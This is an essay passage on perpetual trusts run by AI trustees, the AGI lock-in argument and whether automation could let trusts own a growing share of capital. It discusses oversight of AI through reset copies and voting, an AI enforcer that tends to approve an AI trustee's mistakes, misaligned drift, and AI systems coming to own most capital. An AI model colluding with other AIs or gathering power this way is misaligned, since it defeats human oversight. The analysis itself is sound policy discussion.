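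*Artificial Fiduciaries* (2024), by Zhaoyi Li, takes the opposing view, arguing that AI may one day take on fiduciary duties (the legal duties of someone who acts on another's behalf) in running companies. By Brown's account, Li also worries that users cannot follow an AI's reasoning and that a board might defer to it as a "superdirector", and so insists on keeping a human in the loop. Brown agrees on that point, but the two disagree over whether the law should ever treat the AI as owing duties of its own. A legislature could settle that question by statute.

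An AI could control a trust in practice while a human remains the legal trustee, if the human approves whatever the AI recommends. *The Fiduciary Vacuum* (Erskine, 2026) cites a UBS survey of 317 offices that each manage one rich family's affairs. More than 80% expected to invest in AI within two to three years.

### Trusts with nobody to object

Beneficiaries get in the way of a settlor who wants complete control, because they plead, bargain and sue. A purpose trust instead serves a stated purpose, such as the care of a pet, and has no human beneficiaries who can enforce it. English courts have generally refused to uphold such trusts since 1804 unless the purpose is charitable.

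Crawford (2026), in *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem*, argues that the law traditionally required beneficiaries so that someone with a legal claim would watch the trustee and enforce the trust. American law now permits trusts for animals, cryopreserved remains and other non-charitable purposes, and Crawford thinks it most likely permits a trust to maintain an AI companion forever.

Someone else must then watch the trustee. For a charity, this is usually the state's attorney general. For other purpose trusts, the settlor can name an enforcer with the power to sue. But an enforcer usually has no money at stake, and later enforcers will be strangers to the settlor. Who can revise the purpose depends on the state and the trust's terms. The power may belong to a court or a protector, or may not be assigned to anyone in particular.

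People outside the trust can still challenge it. Greenleaf Trust, a trust company, discusses "revival trusts", which hold a person's wealth while their body is preserved in the hope of reviving them. It warns that disinherited heirs might contest such a trust, or that an attorney general might argue that a perpetual trust without beneficiaries is contrary to public policy.

A settlor could appoint one AI as trustee and another as enforcer. If both learned from the same records, the enforcer would tend to approve the trustee's mistakes. Silent trusts and the use of proxies are already removing some oversight from ordinary trusts, according to Crawford's *Fiduciary Governance Without Beneficiaries* (2026).

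Removing the beneficiaries helps preserve the founder's wishes only if the trustee is loyal. A reliable AI trustee might follow the trust's purpose more closely than any human would, so how long those wishes last depends heavily on whether anyone can build one.

### The argument that AGI makes lock-in possible

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that once artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, it would be feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years. By AGI they mean AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They do not predict that anyone will build such institutions. Their main examples are governments and empires, so applying their argument to private trusts is an inference.

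The first step in the argument is that an AGI could preserve founders' goals better than a written text can. Nobody can now ask the people who wrote the Bible about technologies they never imagined. An AGI could discuss at length with an institution's founders how their goals apply to unusual cases, and remain available to answer questions after they die. If scientists learn to emulate human brains on computers, founders might even store their own minds.

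The stored information must also survive damage. Suppose each copy of a digit has an independent 1% chance of becoming corrupted between checks. If a computer keeps three copies and uses the majority value, the chance of a wrong digit falls to about 0.03%. With five copies it falls to about 0.001%. Repairing the damaged copies at every check stops errors from building up. Because a fire could destroy every copy in one building, the institution would keep copies in many places. It could protect calculations similarly, by running each step on several machines and using the most common result.

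Finnveden and his co-authors would have AI systems carry out the goal instead of human staff, who always have desires of their own. Developers would first test these systems in simulated emergencies. The systems might change their goals as they learn, so the institution would often reset them to a tested state. For an important decision, it could start up an untouched copy of the original AI, explain the situation and ask what to do. To guard against a slanted explanation, it could brief several copies in different ways and let them debate and vote.

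Finally, the institution must protect itself from outsiders. The three authors assume that it already has uncontested military and economic power and can watch and suppress any rival. They consider the storage and protection steps solid, but are less sure that the AI systems would stay loyal.

The philosopher William MacAskill applies this idea to constitutions in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A dominant power would train an AGI to uphold a constitution and give the AGI the means to enforce it, perhaps through police and military robots. The state would store copies of the AGI's neural weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and periodically reload the original to check that its successors still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. A single country could do the same within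 its borders, but the arrangement would last indefinitely only if the country kept its share of world power.

Each step of the argument answers a different cause of drift in a trust:

| Step | Cause of drift in a trust run by people | What an AI trustee could change |
|---|---|---|
| Store the goal in a system that can answer questions | The trust document is vague or out of date | It could give guidance on far more situations than a document can list |
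| Keep many copies | Trustees and protectors die, retire or sell their business | The same decision-maker could stay in office |
| Have AI carry out the goal | Trustees favour their own fees or relatives, and thousands of beneficiaries are costly to manage | It could remove self-interest, if it is loyal, and cut costs |
| Suppress outside interference | Courts and legislatures change the rules | Very little, because a trust depends on them |

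An AI trustee might also help a settlor avoid Pennell and Weisbord's paradox that detailed restrictions tend not to last. The settlor could write a broad document and leave the details to the program's judgment. But this helps only if the program's judgment still resembles the settlor's after the world has changed.

### Paying heirs for "useful employment"

Suppose a settlor signs a trust in 2026 that matches every dollar a descendant earns from "useful employment". By 2090 machines do nearly all paid work. One great-granddaughter spends thirty hours a week caring for elderly neighbours and earns nothing. Her cousin collects $200,000 a year from a friend's company for a job with no real duties. Read literally, the trust pays the great-granddaughter nothing. The cousin may not qualify either, since his employment is hardly useful, and in that case the fund keeps growing while the family receives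 nothing.

A human trustee would probably ask a court to modify the clause because the settlor had not foreseen the change. The judge would then have to decide the clause's purpose. Caring for neighbours should count if the settlor wanted to keep his heirs from idleness, but not if he wanted them to support themselves. Even then, he might not have blamed them for failing when there were no jobs. The beneficiaries would all argue for a generous reading, while a trustee who charges a percentage of the fund would earn more under a strict one. As in Pulitzer's case, the outcome would depend partly on what living people wanted.

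An AI trained on the settlor would have much more evidence of his wishes. Perhaps he refused to support a son who played in an unpaid band, but praised a sister who gave up her job to nurse their mother. If he had discussed a world without jobs while training the program, what he said might settle the matter. The family would also find it harder to wear down the AI, which could give the same answer in 2190 as in 2090.

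Without such a discussion, the records might not distinguish between the possible purposes. The settlor formed his opinions when most people who wanted a job could find one, so he never had to decide whether he valued the wage, the effort or the help to others. Two programs could match every judgment he made and still reach different decisions about his great-granddaughter. It is also unclear which version of him they should imitate. His answer on first hearing that the jobs were gone might have differed from his answer after ten years of watching his grandchildren live without them.

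Finnveden and his co-authors reply that several copies could consider the problem from different starting points, and if they still disagreed, a cautious institution could choose an option that was imperfect but not disastrous. The trust might make modest equal payments and preserve the rest of the capital. That would be sensible, but the trust would be following a default rule for hard cases rather than a decision the settlor had made. Finnveden and his co-authors also mention a more extreme option, in which an institution halts social and technological progress so that such cases never arise, but a private trust has no power to do that.

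### Errors the settlor cannot correct

An AI is aligned if it pursues the goals that people intended to give it. Finnveden and his co-authors wrote in 2023 that nobody had solved the problem of aligning AI, and that remains true at the end of 2026, although AI systems have become far more capable. Developers cannot verify that a system will keep to its intended goal in circumstances very different from the ones they tested. A trust meant to last for centuries would eventually put its trustee in such circumstances.

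The backup methods help less with this than with random errors. If training gave the program a slightly wrong idea of the settlor, every copy would share the mistake, so a vote among them would not correct it. Reloading the original would show only whether later versions matched it. Once the settlor was dead, nobody could check with him whether the original was right.

The three authors expect that enough time and effort could produce an adequate solution. They add that an institution need not be perfectly stable at first, because it could use early methods for a few decades and adopt better ones later. That is reasonable for a government whose founders are still in charge. But in a trust, someone would have to replace the 2026 program after the settlor's death and judge whether the new one was faithful to his goals. Whoever made that choice would have much the same power as a trustee who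 decants the property into a new trust.

Even a perfectly aligned AI trustee would control the property only while courts recognised the trust. A legislature could require human trustees, limit how long existing trusts may last or tax them heavily. Finnveden and his co-authors describe an institution with overwhelming force to resist outside interference, which a trust company in Sioux Falls does not have. The company could move the trust to a friendlier state or lobby, as banks did when they helped to abolish the rule against perpetuities. Protection could last longer in MacAskill's scenario, where a state uses AGI to lock in its own constitution. If that constitution happened to protect perpetual trusts, the trust would last as long as the constitution did, whether or not its trustee was an AI.

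## Could perpetual trusts own a growing share of an automated economy?

A perpetual trust's share of the economy rises only while its property grows faster than everyone else's, and old fortunes have usually grown more slowly. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay of December 2025, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argue that advanced AI could change this and that trusts would be among the winners. The fear that trusts could own a growing share of the economy dates back more than two centuries, to a merchant who tried to make his fortune grow by forbidding anyone to spend it.

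### The Thellusson will

Peter Thellusson died in England in 1797, leaving land that brought in about £5,000 a year and more than £600,000 in other property. His will required the trustees to reinvest the income until all of his children, grandchildren and great-grandchildren alive at his death had died, and then to divide the fund among his surviving descendants. One estimate put the eventual fortune at over £14 million.

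The plan obeyed the rule against perpetuities because its length was set by the lives of people already living when Thellusson died. The courts upheld it in 1799 and again in 1805. Parliament responded with the Accumulations Act 1800, which limited how long later settlors could order trustees to save income. Settlors could choose their own lifetime, 21 years from their death, or the childhood of certain beneficiaries.

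The last of the people whose lives set the trust's term died in 1856. The family then went to court over who the heirs were, and the House of Lords decided the case in 1859. Expenses had consumed so much that the heirs received little more than Thellusson had left. Even modest growth of roughly 5% a year would have brought the fund to £14 million in those 59 years.

In 2009, England dropped its restriction on accumulating income in private trusts but kept one for charities. An English settlor can now order trustees to save income for 125 years, about twice as long as Thellusson's trustees did.

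### Why old fortunes shrink

Besides what lawyers take, heirs spend fortunes, governments tax them, trustees charge fees, and wars destroy them. In a June 2026 interview with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, Patel said that heirs also tend to be worse investors than the people who made the money. Trammell pointed out that other fortunes went to foundations, which spent them.

Even careful heirs could easily fall behind. Patel asked why the Rockefellers do not own everything by now, and suggested that they had no practical way to invest in the whole economy before index funds existed. A small fraction of companies produced most of the growth of the past century, and the wealth of a family that didn't invest in them would have stagnated.

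A trust avoids dividing the fund among heirs, but the number of people it supports still rises. If that number doubles every 25 years, as Waggoner assumes, the fund must grow about 2.8% a year to keep the amount per beneficiary constant, or about 1.9% with 1.6 children per couple. Suppose a fund earns 6% after inflation, loses 2% to fees and taxes, and pays out 3%. It grows at 1% a year, and on Waggoner's assumption the amount per beneficiary halves about every 39 years. Beneficiaries will probably ask for larger payments, which would slow the fund's growth further.

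### From hammers to robots

Trammell and Patel start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth concentrates over generations unless redistribution, wars or spendthrift heirs interrupt the process. The rich save more than the poor, and they earn higher returns.

Trammell and Patel think this was wrong about the past. Capital means everything productive apart from labour, such as machines and buildings, and it has always needed workers. A worker with two hands gains little from a third hammer. So when the rich accumulated more capital, each unit earned less, while wages rose. Capital's share of income in developed countries has mostly stayed between 20% and 40%.

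Full automation would remove this brake. If robots can do all the work, including building more robots, additional capital no longer needs additional workers, so its returns need not fall as it accumulates. Nearly all income would then go to the owners of capital. Wages might still be high in absolute terms, as the two clarified in January 2026, but they would be a tiny share of total income.

Ownership would be very unequal from the start. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in real estate, mostly ordinary homes, which would gain little value from automation.

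If everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return, inequality would be extreme but stable. It would keep rising only if some owners persistently saved more or earned higher returns than others, and Trammell and Patel expect both. Large investors can buy into private companies that small investors cannot, and private companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. New entrepreneurs now reduce old fortunes' share of wealth, but this would stop once machines that people owned did the entrepreneurs' work.

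That would leave spending as the main threat to a large fortune. A family that squandered its capital could not earn it back by working, so Trammell and Patel expect the rich to invest in "commitment technology", devices that stop them or their heirs from spending too fast. Family trusts already do this to some extent. The entail did it more strictly, and an AI that reliably follows a fixed policy might do it better.

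They also expect charitable trusts that spend slowly to gain. American foundations must generally spend at least 5% of their assets each year, but this rule typically does not apply to trusts. If returns were many times higher than 5%, the rule would hardly slow a foundation's growth.

By this reasoning, owners who start rich, save nearly everything and can bind their successors to do the same will own a growing share of the economy. They must also take the right amount of risk, since overly cautious investors fall behind and reckless ones eventually go bust. Thellusson's trustees were instructed to do most of this. A typical perpetual trust instead lets its trustee pay the descendants whenever that seems sensible, and its settlor probably cared more about tax than about accumulation.

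### How fast could a trust's share grow?

Suppose a trust owns 0.1% of all capital, earns 10% a year and reinvests all of it, while all other capital grows at 8%. Each year, the ratio of the trust's capital to all other capital is multiplied by 1.10/1.08, or about 1.0185. After a century, that ratio is about 6.3 times as large, and the trust owns about 0.6% of all capital. The table shows how much this result depends on the difference in growth rates.

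| Trust's growth, with other capital growing at 8% | Share after 100 years | Share after 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.62% | 3.8% |
| 8% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 7% | 0.04% | 0.02% |

If the trust earned 10% a year while all other wealth grew at 8%, its share would rise from 0.1% to half in about 375 years. If it also earned 8%, it would still own 0.1% after a thousand years. Duration alone therefore does not concentrate wealth, but it gives a trust with higher returns more time to compound its advantage.

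A lead of two percentage points is plausible. A 40% tax once every 25 years reduces a fortune by the equivalent of about 2% a year, so the GST tax exemption alone could give a trust roughly this advantage over an equally well-invested fortune that paid the tax in full. The exemption gives no advantage over capital that would not owe the tax anyway, such as a charity's endowment or an ordinary household's savings. A trust that pays its beneficiaries 2% of the fund each year loses the whole lead.

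### Would capital really take nearly all income?

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income but doubts that the share would approach 100%. The outcome depends largely on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace workers with machines. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 2. Piketty's argument holds only if the elasticity is above 1, and most historical estimates are below that.

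Albrecht argues that even that is not enough, because capital must also grow without limit relative to labour unless machines can replace people perfectly in every task. Savers will keep adding capital only while the return covers depreciation and compensates them for waiting. Rapid progress makes last year's machines obsolete, so depreciation might reach 30% a year. If savers also want 3% for waiting, capital must keep returning more than 33% a year, however much of it accumulates. If the return falls below that, accumulation stops, perhaps with capital taking 70% or 80% of income.

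The 30% figure is plausible for AI chips but much too high for buildings or power lines. Self-building robots might meet even a high threshold, but nobody knows whether they would. The arithmetic for trusts is the same either way, because a trust with a two-point lead gains a larger share of capital whether capital earns 40% of income or all of it. But if wages remain a large part of income, workers can save and build new fortunes, which makes such a lead harder to keep.

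The economist Garett Jones raised a more playful objection in a thought experiment presented in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Garett Jones* (2026). He suggested that if AGI makes capital as abundant as air, capital will be free and its owners will earn nothing from it. Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Dos Capital* that if labour and capital are perfect substitutes, labour would be worthless too.

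The most serious objection about substitution is that people want some things to come from other people. Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, described an experiment in which participants would pay much more for a unique art print made by a person than for one made by AI. The premium fell sharply when there were 500 copies, which suggests that participants had valued the connection with the artist.

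Trammell took up this objection in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), and began by making it stronger. He imagined consumers whose satisfaction from machine-made goods K and human services L is 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L). Machine-made goods can give them up to ten units of satisfaction and human services only one, so they do not care much about having humans serve them. But each extra unit of either adds less satisfaction than the last. If human services stay at one unit and prices reflect how much consumers value a little more of each, machine-made goods take 91% of spending when there is one unit of them and 48% when there are five. At ten units the share is only about 1%, because the machines produce so much that an extra unit is worth almost nothing.

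Trammell nonetheless thinks labour's share will probably fall towards zero, because machines will also invent new things to want. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend everything else on singers, but people went on to invent cars and smartphones. Coca-Cola's original drink made up over half of American soda sales in 1940 and makes up under a fifth today, because rivals kept creating new drinks. People also have limited time, so spending an evening with a human performer means giving up whatever the machines can offer.

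A soft drink is a poor comparison for the work of a nurse or a musician, and Trammell concedes that labour has been the main exception to this pattern so far. He attributes this to abilities that machines have lacked but may soon have. I expect human services to slow the shift towards capital for a long time, but I am not confident that they would stop it.

### New owners and old property rights

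Rapid change creates new kinds of capital, which existing owners may not acquire. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit raised this in a comment on the essay, citing *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*. Kulveit thinks AI systems will understand the new opportunities better than people do and will probably end up owning most of the capital. Mowshowitz agrees that this would follow if the law let AIs own property, and finds it odd that Trammell and Patel considered charitable trusts as future owners but not AIs.

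Trammell answered in the interview that buying a share of the whole economy is already fairly easy. Excluding the smallest firms, private companies make up less than 20% of the total value of American firms, and he expected the leading AI developers to go public soon. That would help a trust keep its share of the economy, but a trust that owns a share of everything cannot increase that share unless it spends less than other owners.

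A perpetual trust also depends on property law. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, technology analyst Ben Thompson finds it odd to imagine AI that can do everything while people still control it under the property laws of 2025. If machines did create abundance, he would expect ideas about ownership to change considerably. He also asks why people who had everything they wanted would mind not owning the robots. Trammell and Patel's best answer is that extreme wealth brings political power, which Mowshowitz accepts is a good reason to worry.

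Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive even if workers were no longer needed, because people would keep some power to cause destruction, for example with engineered viruses. Kulveit replies that viruses threaten people more than they threaten a state run by machines, and that a state facing this danger might prefer a smaller and more tightly controlled population. A perpetual trust would be at risk in either case, because a surviving democracy could vote to tax it and whoever replaced a democracy would have no particular reason to honour it.

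### Who would pay a tax on capital?

Trammell and Patel favour a steep, progressive and preferably global tax on capital. They admit it would slow growth, but consider it essentially the only way to stop wealth from concentrating.

Albrecht objects that workers would end up paying for a tax on capital. If savers insist on a certain return after tax, they respond to the tax by saving less. Firms then have less equipment, and wages fall. A worldwide tax would stop owners from moving their money abroad, but they could still spend it instead of investing it. The more easily capital replaces labour, the more the capital stock shrinks.

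This argument is strong while most people still live on wages. It is weaker in a fully automated economy, where there is little wage income left to lose. In a January 2026 addition to the essay, Trammell and Patel described a flat consumption tax whose proceeds the government would share out equally. They said this tax would not discourage saving, but warned that it would not stop ownership from becoming concentrated.

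Albrecht's argument also doesn't apply well to perpetual trusts, because a trust whose terms require it to reinvest everything cannot respond to a tax by spending more. That requirement makes the trust grow, but it also makes the trust easy to tax unless it can move to another jurisdiction.

### Possible limits

The mildest proposal would end the tax break but still allow the trusts. The Obama administration proposed that the GST exemption expire ninety years after a trust began. In 2022 the Biden administration proposed tying the limit to the lifespans of the giver's grandchildren, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Generation-Skipping Transfer Exemption Could Lose Superpowers* (2022). RSM's *White House releases fiscal year 2025 proposed budget* still lists a limit on the exemption among the tax proposals in the March 2024 budget, but EY (2024) judged those proposals unlikely to pass in that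 Congress. Congress has since increased the exemption without adding a time limit.

At 5% a year, a $15 million trust that paid nothing out would grow to about $1.2 billion in the 90 years before the exemption expired. After that, the tax would remove most of the trust's advantage over fortunes held outside it, but the trust itself could continue.

The American Law Institute's limit, which would require a trust to end by the death of the last grandchild, would go further and remove the commitment to save as well as the tax advantage. Heirs could still save everything, but each generation would have to choose to do so.

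Trammell and Patel suggest taxing large inheritances heavily and subsidising small ones. People tend to care less about money for their heirs than about money for themselves, and around half of what they leave is money they would have spent had they lived longer. An inheritance tax should therefore reduce saving by less than a tax on people while they are alive. But lawyers design perpetual trusts so that nobody inherits the principal. To tax these trusts as inheritances, the law would have to treat them as changing hands once a generation. Mowshowitz adds that the very rich might stop dying, in which case they would leave no inheritances to tax.

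A minimum spending rule, like the one for foundations, limits accumulation more directly. A trust that earns 10% a year and must spend 5% of its assets grows at about 4.5%, so its share of total capital shrinks if other capital grows at 8%. But if the trust earned 50% and other capital grew at 40%, the trust would grow at 42.5% under the same rule, and its share would still rise. To keep that share from rising, the minimum would have to increase with returns.

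Legislators would also have to define spending. Trammell and Patel expect some owners to choose spending that is close to investment, such as research. A trustee could also try to count a payment into another trust as spending. Mowshowitz fears that owners who must get rid of money would waste enormous amounts of it.

These limits are harder to enforce if trusts can move. A state that restored the rule against perpetuities on its own would probably lose trust business to South Dakota. A federal limit on the GST exemption avoids that problem, because the tax applies to American settlors whichever state they use. A tax on capital itself faces the same kind of competition, but between countries.

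Trammell and Patel expect tax competition between countries to get worse, since factories that need no workers can go almost anywhere. Owners can also shift their capital without moving existing machines, by reinvesting their returns abroad. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and one of them raises its tax. If the investor earns a 5% annual return and reinvests all of it in the other country, that country will hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the first in around a decade. With a return of 100%, this takes less than a year. Land and other natural resources cannot leave, but they earn only about 5% of world income, which limits what a tax on them could raise.

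Countries can sometimes force tax havens to cooperate. In 2010 the United States got Switzerland to give up its banking secrecy by threatening a 30% tax on payments from America to banks that hid American customers. That worked because Switzerland needed the American economy far more than America needed Switzerland's. Trammell and Patel warn that in an automated world, a country that attracted most of the world's capital could soon outgrow all the others combined, and the others might then be too weak to threaten it.
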